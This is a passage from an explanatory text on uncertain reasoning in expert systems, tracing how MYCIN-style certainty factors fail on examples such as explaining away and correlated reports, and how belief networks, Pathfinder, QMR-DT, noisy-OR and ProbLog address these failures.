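P(burglary | alarm)               = 0.01 / 0.0199    = 0.50
P(burglary | alarm, earthquake)   = 0.01
```

The alarm raises the probability of a burglary from 0.01 to about 0.50. News of the earthquake returns it to 0.01, because the earthquake would have set off the alarm with or without a burglar. This is called explaining away. Burglaries and earthquakes are independent until the alarm sounds, after which evidence for one is evidence against the other.

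The rule "IF alarm THEN burglary" needs a different certainty factor (CF) depending on what Holmes knows about a possible earthquake. On Heckerman's likelihood-ratio scale, the CF is 0.99 if he doesn't know whether there was an earthquake, 0 if he knows there was one, and 1 if he knows there was none.

Explaining away is common in diagnosis. Heckerman's encyclopedia article discusses a car that won't start, perhaps because the battery is dead or the tank is empty. If the radio is dead too, a dead battery becomes more likely and an empty tank less likely. Few mechanics would think to write a rule linking a dead radio to the amount of petrol in the tank.

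### Rules for every combination

Heckerman tries to repair this by adding the rule "IF earthquake THEN burglary" with a CF of −0.7, but the rule causes a new error. If nobody has reported an alarm, news of an earthquake should not affect the probability of a burglary, yet the new rule lowers it. With the figures above, the rule needs a CF of −0.99 to cancel the alarm's effect. On a day without an alarm, that same rule would cut the probability of a burglary from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

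A builder can instead write a rule for each combination of observations. These are the rules for burglary that Heckerman and Horvitz suggest, with their own illustrative CFs:

| | Earthquake on the radio | No earthquake on the radio |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour phones | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Neighbour does not phone | −0.01 | −0.05 |

Four rules are manageable, but suppose the broadcast is garbled and Holmes has to judge from ten small clues whether there was an earthquake. Ten yes-or-no clues and the phone call can combine in 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways, each needing its own rule, and each further clue doubles the number. If Holmes then realises that it is April Fools' Day and that he played a trick on this neighbour a year ago, the number of rules doubles again, even though the date affects only how far he should trust the phone call.

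The builder could avoid this growth by having the program first calculate the probability *q* of an earthquake from the clues alone. If the clues have no other bearing on burglary, one formula then covers every combination of clues when the alarm has sounded:

P(burglary | alarm) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99*q*)

If *q* is 0.01, the formula gives 0.50 as before. If the clues raise *q* to 0.1, it gives 0.09, and if an earthquake is certain, it gives 0.01. The formula replaces more than a thousand rules, but it depends on the program's belief about earthquakes. Whoever writes it needs to know what else can set off the alarm, so the rule about alarms and burglars can no longer be written separately.

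### The sprinkler and the rain

Pearl divided semantic modularity into two principles. Under the principle of locality, a program that knows A may apply "IF A THEN B" whatever else it knows. The alarm rule violates this, because its effect depends on the news about the earthquake. Under the principle of detachment, the program may use A without regard to how it came to believe A. Two rules about a lawn show what can go wrong:

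```
IF  the sprinkler was on   THEN  the grass is wet
IF  the grass is wet       THEN  it rained last night
```

Each rule is reasonable by itself, but a program that chains them will treat a running sprinkler as evidence of rain. A running sprinkler is no evidence of rain, and if we already know the grass is wet, learning that the sprinkler is on makes rain less likely.

The alarm figures show how large this error can be. Suppose Holmes hears about an earthquake and nobody has phoned. The program infers that the alarm sounded, applies the alarm rule with its CF of 0.99, and raises the probability of a burglary from 0.01 to 0.50, when it should have stayed at 0.01.

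In *Embracing Causality in Default Reasoning*, Pearl (1987) compares two ways of coming to believe that a boy, Joe, can read. If Joe recites Shakespeare, he can probably read, and so he is probably over seven. If his father is a professor of English, Joe may well read early, but this is no reason to think he is over seven. The rule "IF Joe can read THEN he is over seven" should fire in the first situation but not in the second, although the program believes that Joe can read in both.

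A builder might add an exception to the rule, "UNLESS his father is a professor of English". Pearl argues that this is inadequate because there are far too many such exceptions to list, and because this one would also block reasonable conclusions. For example, if a test shows that Joe reads like a ten-year-old, it is reasonable to infer that he is over seven, whatever his father does.

He proposed labelling each rule as causal or evidential. "Sprinkler, so wet grass" is causal, and "wet grass, so rain" is evidential. The program may not apply an evidential rule to a belief that rests only on causal rules, so it can't infer rain from the sprinkler. It can still infer rain from grass that looks cold and shiny, and predict wet shoes from the sprinkler.

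This prevents the worst mistakes without numbers, but it does not by itself make the program withdraw a belief in rain when it finds that the sprinkler was on. Pearl acknowledged that a full treatment also needs some measure of how strongly a cause explains an observation. A burnt-out starter explains a car's failure to start so well that nobody should also blame the battery, whereas a well-educated father explains Joe's reading only weakly.

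In a footnote, he remarks that MYCIN's rules always led from evidence to hypotheses. With only such rules, Holmes's program would never make the sprinkler mistake. But it would also fail to explain anything away, so the probability of a burglary would stay at 0.50 after the news of the earthquake. MYCIN also used some evidence that was not an effect of the infection. Clancey's Rule 535 went from alcoholism, which makes some infections more likely, to the bacteria responsible.

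### Several reports from one source

Detachment also fails when several pieces of evidence come from the same source. *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems* (Henrion, 1986) uses the Chernobyl example, in which all the news reports of thousands of deaths go back to one telephone interview. A rule-based program records that each report supports the claim but not where the report came from, so it gives the reports too much weight. No single CF on a rule about newspaper reports can fit both these reports and independent ones, since a report from a source the program has already counted should have a CF of 0. Heckerman adds that the program gives the evidence too little weight when the sources are negatively correlated.

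### When simple combination is exactly right

In some problems, the simple arithmetic gives exact answers. Heckerman and Horvitz use two urns, the first with two black balls and one white, the second with one black and two white. If someone draws balls from one of the urns and puts each ball back, every black ball doubles the odds that it is the first urn and every white ball halves them, regardless of earlier draws. The CFs therefore stay fixed at 0.5 for a black ball and −0.5 for a white one.

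This no longer works if the person doesn't put the balls back. If the first ball was black, drawing a second black ball proves that the urn is the first one, because the other urn had only one black ball. A black ball drawn after a white one only doubles the odds that it is the first urn.

A program can combine several rules for one hypothesis exactly if it meets these conditions:

- Its findings are conditionally independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. With three or more rival hypotheses, this is almost never possible if several findings bear on each.
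- The number on each rule is a likelihood ratio, or a CF that corresponds to one.
- If a finding bears on two hypotheses, as the alarm does on burglary and earthquake, no other evidence bears on either of them.

In a chain of rules from A to B to C, A and C must be conditionally independent given B and also given its negation, and the program needs a number for the degree of belief in C when B is false.

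Certainty factors as Shortliffe and Buchanan first defined them do not meet the requirement for likelihood ratios, because they also depend on the prior probability. Horvitz and Heckerman trace the use of likelihood ratios as a measure of evidence to Charles Peirce, who in 1878 proposed adding their logarithms and called these logarithms weights of evidence.

They also show that the numbers MYCIN's experts often gave, which were closer to posterior probabilities, cannot be modular. If the probability of a hypothesis given a finding stayed the same whatever else the program knew, other evidence could not change it. If this were required for every finding, the program could not learn anything.

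Heckerman and Horvitz find it hard to imagine a real field that has only two-way choices and no finding that bears on more than one hypothesis. They are probably right about whole knowledge bases, but part of a knowledge base may come close. An example is a part that covers repeated laboratory tests for a single infection, where the tests' errors are unrelated.

The argument shows when separate rules must give wrong answers, but not how large the errors will be. The jars and the alarm are extreme examples because one bean or one earthquake can settle the question. In the earlier example with three organisms, MYCIN's arithmetic was wrong by only ten percentage points, which may not change the choice of drug.

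### Larger rules and shorter chains

Shortliffe and Buchanan had advised rule-writers to put dependent findings in a single rule. This is good advice when the findings are few and the builder knows about the dependence in advance, as Warner's team did with clubbing and cyanosis. In the Chernobyl example, nobody writing the rules knows which reports will turn out to share a source. In the Holmes example, the single rule would have to include the phone call, the radio and the date, and combining findings in this way is what made the number of combinations grow.

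MYCIN also handled grouped findings too crudely. Heckerman showed in 1986 that its functions for AND and OR violate the conditional independence that its function for combining separate rules requires, and he recommended avoiding the AND and OR functions.

Keeping chains short is another possible defence, though only a partial one. Each extra link adds an independence assumption, so MYCIN's short chains probably did limit its errors. But a single rule was enough to cause the problems in the jelly bean, alarm and news report examples.

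Removing a link can even make things worse. Suppose two neighbours always phone Holmes when his alarm sounds, and each also phones by mistake on 1 per cent of other days. Today both have phoned. A chain from the calls to the alarm and from the alarm to burglary gives the correct probability of burglary, 0.50. A builder who wants shorter chains might write a rule from each call directly to burglary. Each call has a likelihood ratio of about 50 for burglary, and combining the two rules gives a probability of 0.96.

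The direct rules go wrong because both calls depend on the same alarm, which an earthquake could have set off. Heckerman considers the CF model better here because it can include the alarm as a step, and so represent a dependence that the simple form of Bayes' theorem would miss if applied directly to the calls.

### D'Ambrosio's incremental scheme

Bruce D'Ambrosio, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, responded to Heckerman and Horvitz in the late 1980s in *Process, Structure, and Modularity in Reasoning with Uncertainty*. He argued that the debate had concentrated on how to calculate with evidence and neglected how a program builds and revises its picture of a situation. His system used a truth maintenance system, which records the assumptions each conclusion depends on.

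He tested it on the jelly beans. The builder states the probability of each colour for each jar once, and the program adds a draw to its model each time a bean is drawn. The probability that the beans came from the all-white jar began at 0.33, then rose to 0.67 after one white bean and 0.80 after a second. These values are correct, and the same statements would work for any sequence of colours.

In the Chernobyl example, a radio report gave the claim of thousands dead a probability of 0.7. When a newspaper report arrived, the program had to determine whether the two reports were independent. It classed them as probably independent, recorded independence as an assumption and raised the probability to 0.91, the same figure that MYCIN's function gives for two CFs of 0.7. When it later received information that both reports had the same source, it withdrew the assumption, and the probability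 returned to 0.7.

This helps with the shared-source problem, because the program can revise how the evidence fits together without starting again. But it does not solve the problem for separate rules that give each finding a fixed weight. D'Ambrosio wrote his statements about the jars in the style of rules, but they are parts of a probability model. They give the probability of each colour for each jar, and the program treats "which jar" as one variable with three values.

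The program also has to represent the possibility that two reports share a source. In the example, he supplied the possible sources and their probabilities himself. The system was an early prototype, barely fast enough for his own experiments, and its methods for controlling the reasoning covered only a few special cases.

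## Belief networks and what they cost

A belief network, also called a Bayesian network, is a probability model like D'Ambrosio's statements about the jars, but it can cover many variables. It consists of a graph and a set of tables. The graph has a node for each uncertain variable, and its arrows usually run from causes to effects. The arrows must not form a cycle. A variable's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, and its table gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values.

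### A car that won't start

Here is a network for the car in the previous section, with invented figures:

```
flat battery  -->  silent radio
flat battery  -->  car won't start
empty tank    -->  car won't start
```

A flat battery has a probability of 0.02 and an empty tank 0.03. The radio is silent with a probability of 0.95 if the battery is flat and 0.01 if it is not. The last table has four entries:

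| Probability that the car won't start | Petrol in the tank | Tank empty |
|---|---|---|
| Battery good | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Battery flat | 0.90 | 0.995 |

The missing arrows are claims too. With no arrow or common cause between battery and tank, the network treats them as independent. With no arrow from tank to radio, the tank has no bearing on the radio once the state of the battery is known. In general, as Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993) explain in *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems*, a variable whose parents are known is independent of everything except its own descendants. The probability of any complete state of affairs is then a product with one factor from each table:

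P(battery, tank, radio, start) = P(battery) × P(tank) × P(radio | battery) × P(start | battery, tank)

For a flat battery, petrol in the tank, a silent radio and a car that won't start, this is 0.02 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 0.017. Adding up such products answers any question about the car:

| What the driver knows | Flat battery | Empty tank |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 3% |
| The car won't start | 33% | 51% |
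| The car won't start and the radio is silent | 98% | 5% |
| The radio is silent, but nobody has tried the car | 66% | 3% |

The silent radio almost rules out the tank as the cause in the third row, but doesn't change the likelihood of that cause in the fourth. The network gets both rows right without a rule linking the radio to petrol.

### How many numbers a network needs

A full description of four yes/no variables takes 15 numbers. The network takes eight: one each for the battery and the tank, two for the radio and four for starting. A fuel gauge that depends on both tank and battery would add four numbers to the network and 16 to the full description.

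Spiegelhalter and his co-authors describe a real example, the CHILD network for diagnosing "blue" babies, whose blood carries too little oxygen. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London has to make a preliminary diagnosis from information another hospital reports by telephone. CHILD has 20 variables and needs 230 numbers. A full description would need more than a million, even if every variable had only two values.

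The team had first tried a network in which the disease pointed directly to each finding, which is the simple form of Bayes' theorem drawn as a graph, but the results were disappointing. CHILD adds the workings of the body between the disease and the findings. The disease affects the mixing of blood in the heart and the state of the lungs, these affect the oxygen level, and the oxygen level affects what the laboratory reports. CHILD also represents a fact separately from the report of it. Electrocardiogram reports wrongly show a thickened left ventricle in 5 per cent of babies without one and miss it in 10 per cent of babies with one. One positive report raises the probability of a particular defect, a blocked outlet from the heart to the lungs, from 22 to 64 per cent.

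### Passing messages

Adding up every combination works for four variables but not for forty. In 1982 Pearl published a faster method for trees, and he and Kim soon extended it to graphs in which a node can have several parents, provided there is only one path between any two nodes. Each node stores the support from its causes and the support from its effects separately, and exchanges short messages with its neighbours.

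In the laboratory example from the first section, streptococci make up 10 per cent of the specimens and grow in chains 90 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for other cocci. Suppose a technician working from a blurred slide reports chains, and that the probability of such a report is 0.8 if chains are present and 0.2 if they are not.

1. The report node sends the numbers 0.8 and 0.2 to the chains node.
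2. The chains node works out how probable the report is for each kind of organism. For a streptococcus it is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and for the others 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23. It sends these two numbers on.
3. The streptococcus node multiplies them by its prior probabilities, 0.1 and 0.9, and gets 0.074 and 0.207. The probability of streptococcus is now 26 per cent.

Messages also travel down, from causes to effects. When a node sends a message to a neighbour, it leaves out whatever it received from that neighbour, so a node never gets its own evidence back as if it were new. The method also handles the sprinkler example correctly. If nobody has looked at the grass, the grass node sends the rain node the same number for "rain" as for "no rain", so a running sprinkler doesn't change the probability of rain.

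The order in which messages are processed affects speed but not the answer. *Probabilistic Reasoning About Ship Images*, by Booker and Hota, reports results for a network of 24 nodes with eight pieces of evidence arriving together. The program needed 195 updates when it always handled the latest message first, 108 when it took nodes in order of arrival, and 71 when it made a node wait whenever more messages were on their way to it.

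Many real graphs have loops. In CHILD the disease affects both the heart and the lungs, and both affect the oxygen level, so messages could go round and the program would count the same evidence again. The statisticians Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published a general method in 1988:

1. Link any two parents that share a child, and drop the arrowheads.
2. Add links until every loop of four or more nodes has a shortcut across it.
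3. Gather the nodes into clusters in which each node is linked to all the others, and arrange the clusters in a tree.
4. Pass messages between neighbouring clusters about the variables they share.

The answers are exact, but the computation required grows with the size of the largest cluster, since ten yes/no variables have 1,024 combinations and thirty have more than a billion. Such graphs could become large. The full network of MUNIN, a Danish program that diagnoses muscle and nerve disorders from electrical recordings, has more than 1,000 variables and about 1,400 arrows.

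### What the builders kept and what they gave up

Much of this would have been familiar to MYCIN's team. An expert still supplies the knowledge and a general inference engine still applies it, so the same engine can run both the car network and the babies network. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe describe the belief network as similar to the certainty-factor model but firmly grounded in probability theory. Experience with structure also carried over. Henrion, Breese and Horvitz (1991) report in *Decision Analysis and Expert Systems* that people who build either kind of model often claim that getting the structure right matters far more than precise numbers.

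Belief networks changed what modularity meant. The number on a rule had to be right whatever other information the program had, but a table entry only has to be right given the values of the parents. A mechanic who finds that radios fail more often than she thought can change the 0.01 and leave everything else alone. If she realises that cold nights both flatten batteries and stop healthy engines from starting, she has to add a variable with two arrows and replace two tables. That is more work than adding a rule, but she can see from the graph which tables to replace. If she overlooks a dependence, the graph will omit it too, and the network will be wrong in the same way as the rules.

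### Ten classes of ship

Booker and Hota compared the two approaches directly. Their program helped US Navy observers distinguish ten similar classes of ship in poor images. The first version used PROSPECTOR's method, with 598 propositions and more than 1,000 links. It ranked the correct class first for 85 of 101 images.

Keeping it up to date was harder. It contained 2,726 interrelated probabilities, and so many changed each time the expert refined a description that the team built a spreadsheet to track them. The Navy eventually wanted about 640 classes.

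They rebuilt the part that dealt with views from above, using Pearl and Kim's method. PROSPECTOR's method had needed a separate true-or-false proposition for each possibility, while a node in the new network could have several values, such as a square, round or tapered stern. The network shrank from 181 nodes and 297 links to 36 nodes and 35 links. Because the arrows ran from the class of ship to its features, the tables no longer depended on how many ships of each class there were, so they no longer needed the spreadsheet.

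The new version's only advantage was that it was easier to maintain. Both versions ranked the correct class first for the same 39 of 52 images. Booker and Hota expected accuracy to stay the same because the old version's numbers were consistent and its network was a tree, and under those conditions PROSPECTOR's method obeys probability theory.

### Pathfinder: same numbers, three methods

Pathfinder, the lymph node program, worked mainly from what a pathologist saw under the microscope. It covered more than 50 diseases at first and 63 later. Heckerman and his colleagues first used a method inspired by Dempster-Shafer theory, then switched to the simple form of Bayes' theorem without telling their expert, Bharat Nathwani. After a few cases, Nathwani called the program fantastic and asked what they had done to it.

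The formal comparison mentioned earlier used 24 difficult cases. All three methods worked from the same probabilities, and the expert rated their output without knowing which was which. Heckerman also used the expert's judgments of how bad each wrong diagnosis would be for a patient to measure the harm in micromorts (one-in-a-million chances of death).

| Method | Expert's rating (0 to 10) | Cases with the best diagnosis (of 24) | Average harm in micromorts |
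|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 | 831 |
| Likelihood ratios, also assuming independence given "not this disease" | 7.33 | 17 | 831 |
| Dempster-Shafer variant | 0.03 | 12 | 10,587 |

The last row is not a fair test of Dempster-Shafer theory. Heckerman admits that the group knew little about uncertain reasoning when it devised the method. The method combined only evidence in favour of a disease, so a finding that ruled a disease out left that disease's score unchanged.

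The second method is close to certainty factors, and its extra assumption makes the probabilities of different diseases more alike. Suppose three diseases are equally common and produce each of ten independent findings with probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. If a patient has all ten findings, simple Bayes gives the first disease a probability of 95 per cent. The second method, after scaling the results to add up to 1, gives it only 57 per cent. In five of the 24 cases, the expert preferred the second method's answer. Heckerman explains that some findings were related, so both methods gave them too much weight, and the second method's extra assumption partly made up for this.

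### Pathfinder with dependencies

Heckerman and the expert then tried to represent those relations by drawing one belief network for the whole field, but failed. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* describes how they succeeded by comparing two similar diseases at a time. For each pair, the expert drew a small network of the features that help tell the two diseases apart, and a program merged these into one large network.

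A second technique reduced the number of probabilities. For each feature, the expert grouped together the diseases that the feature did not help tell apart. One feature needed only five sets of probabilities for all 63 diseases.

| | Pathfinder III (simple Bayes) | Pathfinder IV (belief network) |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities in the model | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities the expert supplied | 16,620 | 13,736 |
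| Hours spent on structure | 8 | 43 |
| Hours spent on probabilities | 35 to 40 | 39 |
| Expert's average rating, 53 cases | 7.99 | 8.94 |
| Cases with the best diagnosis (of 53) | 47 | 50 |
| Average harm in micromorts | 340 | 16 |

The better ratings are unlikely to be due to chance. The fall in harm is less certain, because it comes from the few cases in which either version chose a worse diagnosis than the expert would have, and Heckerman puts the probability of so large a difference arising by chance at 8 per cent. The expert whose judgement served as the standard had also supplied the knowledge.

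Heckerman looked into the 12 cases in which the network did clearly better. The pathologist had entered features that depended on one another in only three of them. In five, the network had helped earlier, when the expert was estimating the probabilities. Without the network, the expert had to average over several types of cell in his head to give the colour of a cell's cytoplasm in a given disease. The network let him answer for each type separately.

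The table leaves out some of the labour. The method of merging small networks was guaranteed to work only if no probability was 0, and many of Pathfinder's probabilities were 0. The expert therefore spent more than eight hours checking the merged graph by hand, which he called "quite painful".

### Noisy-OR

Tables grow quickly when an effect has many causes. A fever with ten possible causes needs 1,024 probabilities. The usual shortcut is the noisy-OR. It assumes that each cause, when present, produces the effect with its own probability and independently of the others. The effect is then absent only if every cause fails:

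P(effect) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … for the causes that are present

Ten causes now need ten numbers, plus a "leak" probability for causes outside the model. In the car example, a flat battery stops the car with probability 0.90 and an empty tank with probability 0.95, so the two together stop it with probability 1 − 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.995, the figure in the table.

The noisy-OR uses the same arithmetic as MYCIN's function for two rules that agree. This arithmetic assumes independence, which is often reasonable for several causes of one effect, as in the noisy-OR, but usually fails for several pieces of evidence for one hypothesis, as in MYCIN. The noisy-OR still goes wrong when one disease hides the symptoms of another, or when two conditions do harm only in combination.

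### Rebuilding INTERNIST-1 as QMR-DT

INTERNIST-1's successor was QMR (Quick Medical Reference). Its knowledge base took more than 25 person-years to build, according to *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model*. A group centred on Stanford turned the INTERNIST-1 knowledge base of about 1986 into a belief network called QMR-DT. Shwe and Cooper, in *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network*, describe it as a layer of 534 diseases above a layer of 4,040 findings, with 40,740 arrows between them.

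Randolph Miller, one of INTERNIST-1's developers, translated its frequency numbers into probabilities for use in noisy-ORs. Frequencies 1 to 5 became 0.025, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.985. The prior probabilities came from the records of about 192,000 patients who left American hospitals in 1984.

Before the results were in, *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* suggested that the network might significantly outperform QMR. Middleton, Shwe and colleagues (1991) ran the test in *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, on 23 teaching cases with one disease each:

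| Rank of the correct disease | QMR | QMR-DT | Simple Bayes with the same numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| In the top five | 21 | 18 | 20 |
| In the top twenty | 22 | 20 | 23 |
| Time per case | 5 to 20 seconds | 94 minutes on average | 3 seconds on average |

QMR-DT did not differ significantly from simple Bayes or QMR. The cases suited simple Bayes, which assumes that a patient has only one disease, and did not test QMR-DT's ability to handle several. QMR was also at a disadvantage, because its designers meant doctors to use it interactively. Still, years of work on the probabilities had produced no measurable gain over INTERNIST-1's style of scoring.

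Using real statistics also caused problems. The rounded hospital figures listed 3,000 patients with primary aldosteronism, a hormone disorder, and 3,000 of them were women. The program therefore treated the disease as impossible in men. When a case involved a man who had it, the program gave the correct diagnosis a probability of 0, which no amount of evidence could raise. Middleton and colleagues had to add 1,000 men to the figures by hand.

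Shwe and Cooper tried two much harder cases. In one, QMR-DT ranked the three correct diagnoses in the top three places. The other had five correct diagnoses, and QMR-DT ranked one of them, secondary pulmonary hypertension, 211th, while giving the primary form a probability of 99 per cent. Another of the five, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), is a common cause of the secondary form. QMR-DT could not use this connection because it had no arrows between diseases, although INTERNIST-1 had included such links.

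### Why inference can take so long

QMR-DT was slow because its diseases could combine in 2⁵³⁴ ways. Shwe and Cooper calculated that a machine doing 100 billion multiplications a second would need more than 10¹⁴⁴ years to go through them all.

The quickscore algorithm from *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* uses the noisy-OR. The probability that a finding is absent is a product with one factor per disease, so the program can handle the diseases one at a time. The probability that a finding is present is 1 minus such a product, and multiplying these expressions out doubles the number of terms with each positive finding. The teaching cases averaged 18 positive findings, which gives about 262,000 terms. One of the hard cases had 51, which gives more than two quadrillion.

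Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard, so a method that was fast on every network would also quickly solve a large family of problems for which nobody has a fast method. One such problem is deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of statements satisfies a list of logical conditions. A network can represent this problem with a node for each statement, true with probability 1/2, a node for each condition below the statements it mentions, and a final node for "all conditions hold". The conditions can be satisfied exactly when the final node has a probability above 0 of being true. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that guaranteeing even an approximate answer is NP-hard.

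These results concern the worst case, and many networks are easy. Pathfinder usually took less than a second, although a few features in its largest cluster took almost 20 minutes. For QMR-DT, Shwe and Cooper used random sampling, with runs of up to 64 hours. *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* later found sampling alone unreliable across a set of hard cases. It got consistent results by first computing upper and lower bounds on the probabilities, then using them to choose among the samples.

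Another solution is to build only the part of the network that a case needs. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* describes a general diagnostic program from 2022 that first lists the diseases that explain at least one of the patient's abnormal findings, then builds a small network for those diseases.

### Where the numbers come from

Heckerman (1995) explains in *A Tutorial on Learning With Bayesian Networks* how an interviewer can get a probability from an expert by using a wheel of fortune with a shaded region. The expert says which is more likely, the event or the wheel stopping in the shaded region, and the interviewer adjusts the shading until the two seem equally likely. Nobody can tell 0.601 from 0.599 this way, but few decisions depend on such a difference. *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?*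 studies this tolerance for imprecision in a large medical network, and it is consistent with the rounding experiment on MYCIN.

Building belief networks still takes expert labour. *Experience in Developing an FHIR Medical Data Management Platform* describes a system from 2019 with models for 128 diagnoses. Experts filled in the tables from clinical guidelines, and a model went into use only after at least two experts agreed on it.

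### Rules about any object

A belief network has a fixed list of variables, so a network with one node for "the organism" can't describe a patient with two organisms. To handle the second, the builder has to add another set of nodes and copy the tables. MYCIN's rule about streptococci, by contrast, applied to every organism from every culture.

Probabilistic logic programs bring back rules with variables in them. The best-known language of this kind is ProbLog, and the usual account of what such programs mean comes from the computer scientist Taisuke Sato in 1995. This one describes an infection, with invented figures:

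```
0.1 :: infected(ann)
0.8 :: passes(X, Y)

infected(Y)  IF  contact(X, Y) and infected(X) and passes(X, Y)
```

The rule is certain, and all the uncertainty is in the first two lines. These lines stand for independent tosses of weighted coins, one for Ann and one for each pair of people. Each combination of results gives an ordinary set of facts, from which conclusions follow by the rule. The probability of a conclusion is the total probability of the combinations in which it follows.

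Suppose Ann meets Bob and Carl, and each of them later meets Dan. The probability that the infection reaches Dan through Bob is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064, and it is the same through Carl. MYCIN's function would combine the two routes into 0.124, which is impossible because Ann is the only source and her probability of being infected is 0.1. The logic program treats Ann's infection as a single event shared by both routes and gets 0.1 × (1 − 0.36 × 0.36), or 0.087.

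Adding a hundred more people would require more facts about who met whom, but no more rules. Adding a rule also doesn't require changing the old ones, provided the coins really are independent. If Bob and Carl share a flat where an open window makes both of them less likely to pass the infection on, the program needs another coin for the window. Inference is no easier, because answering a question about particular people means working through a network of their coins, which is also NP-hard.
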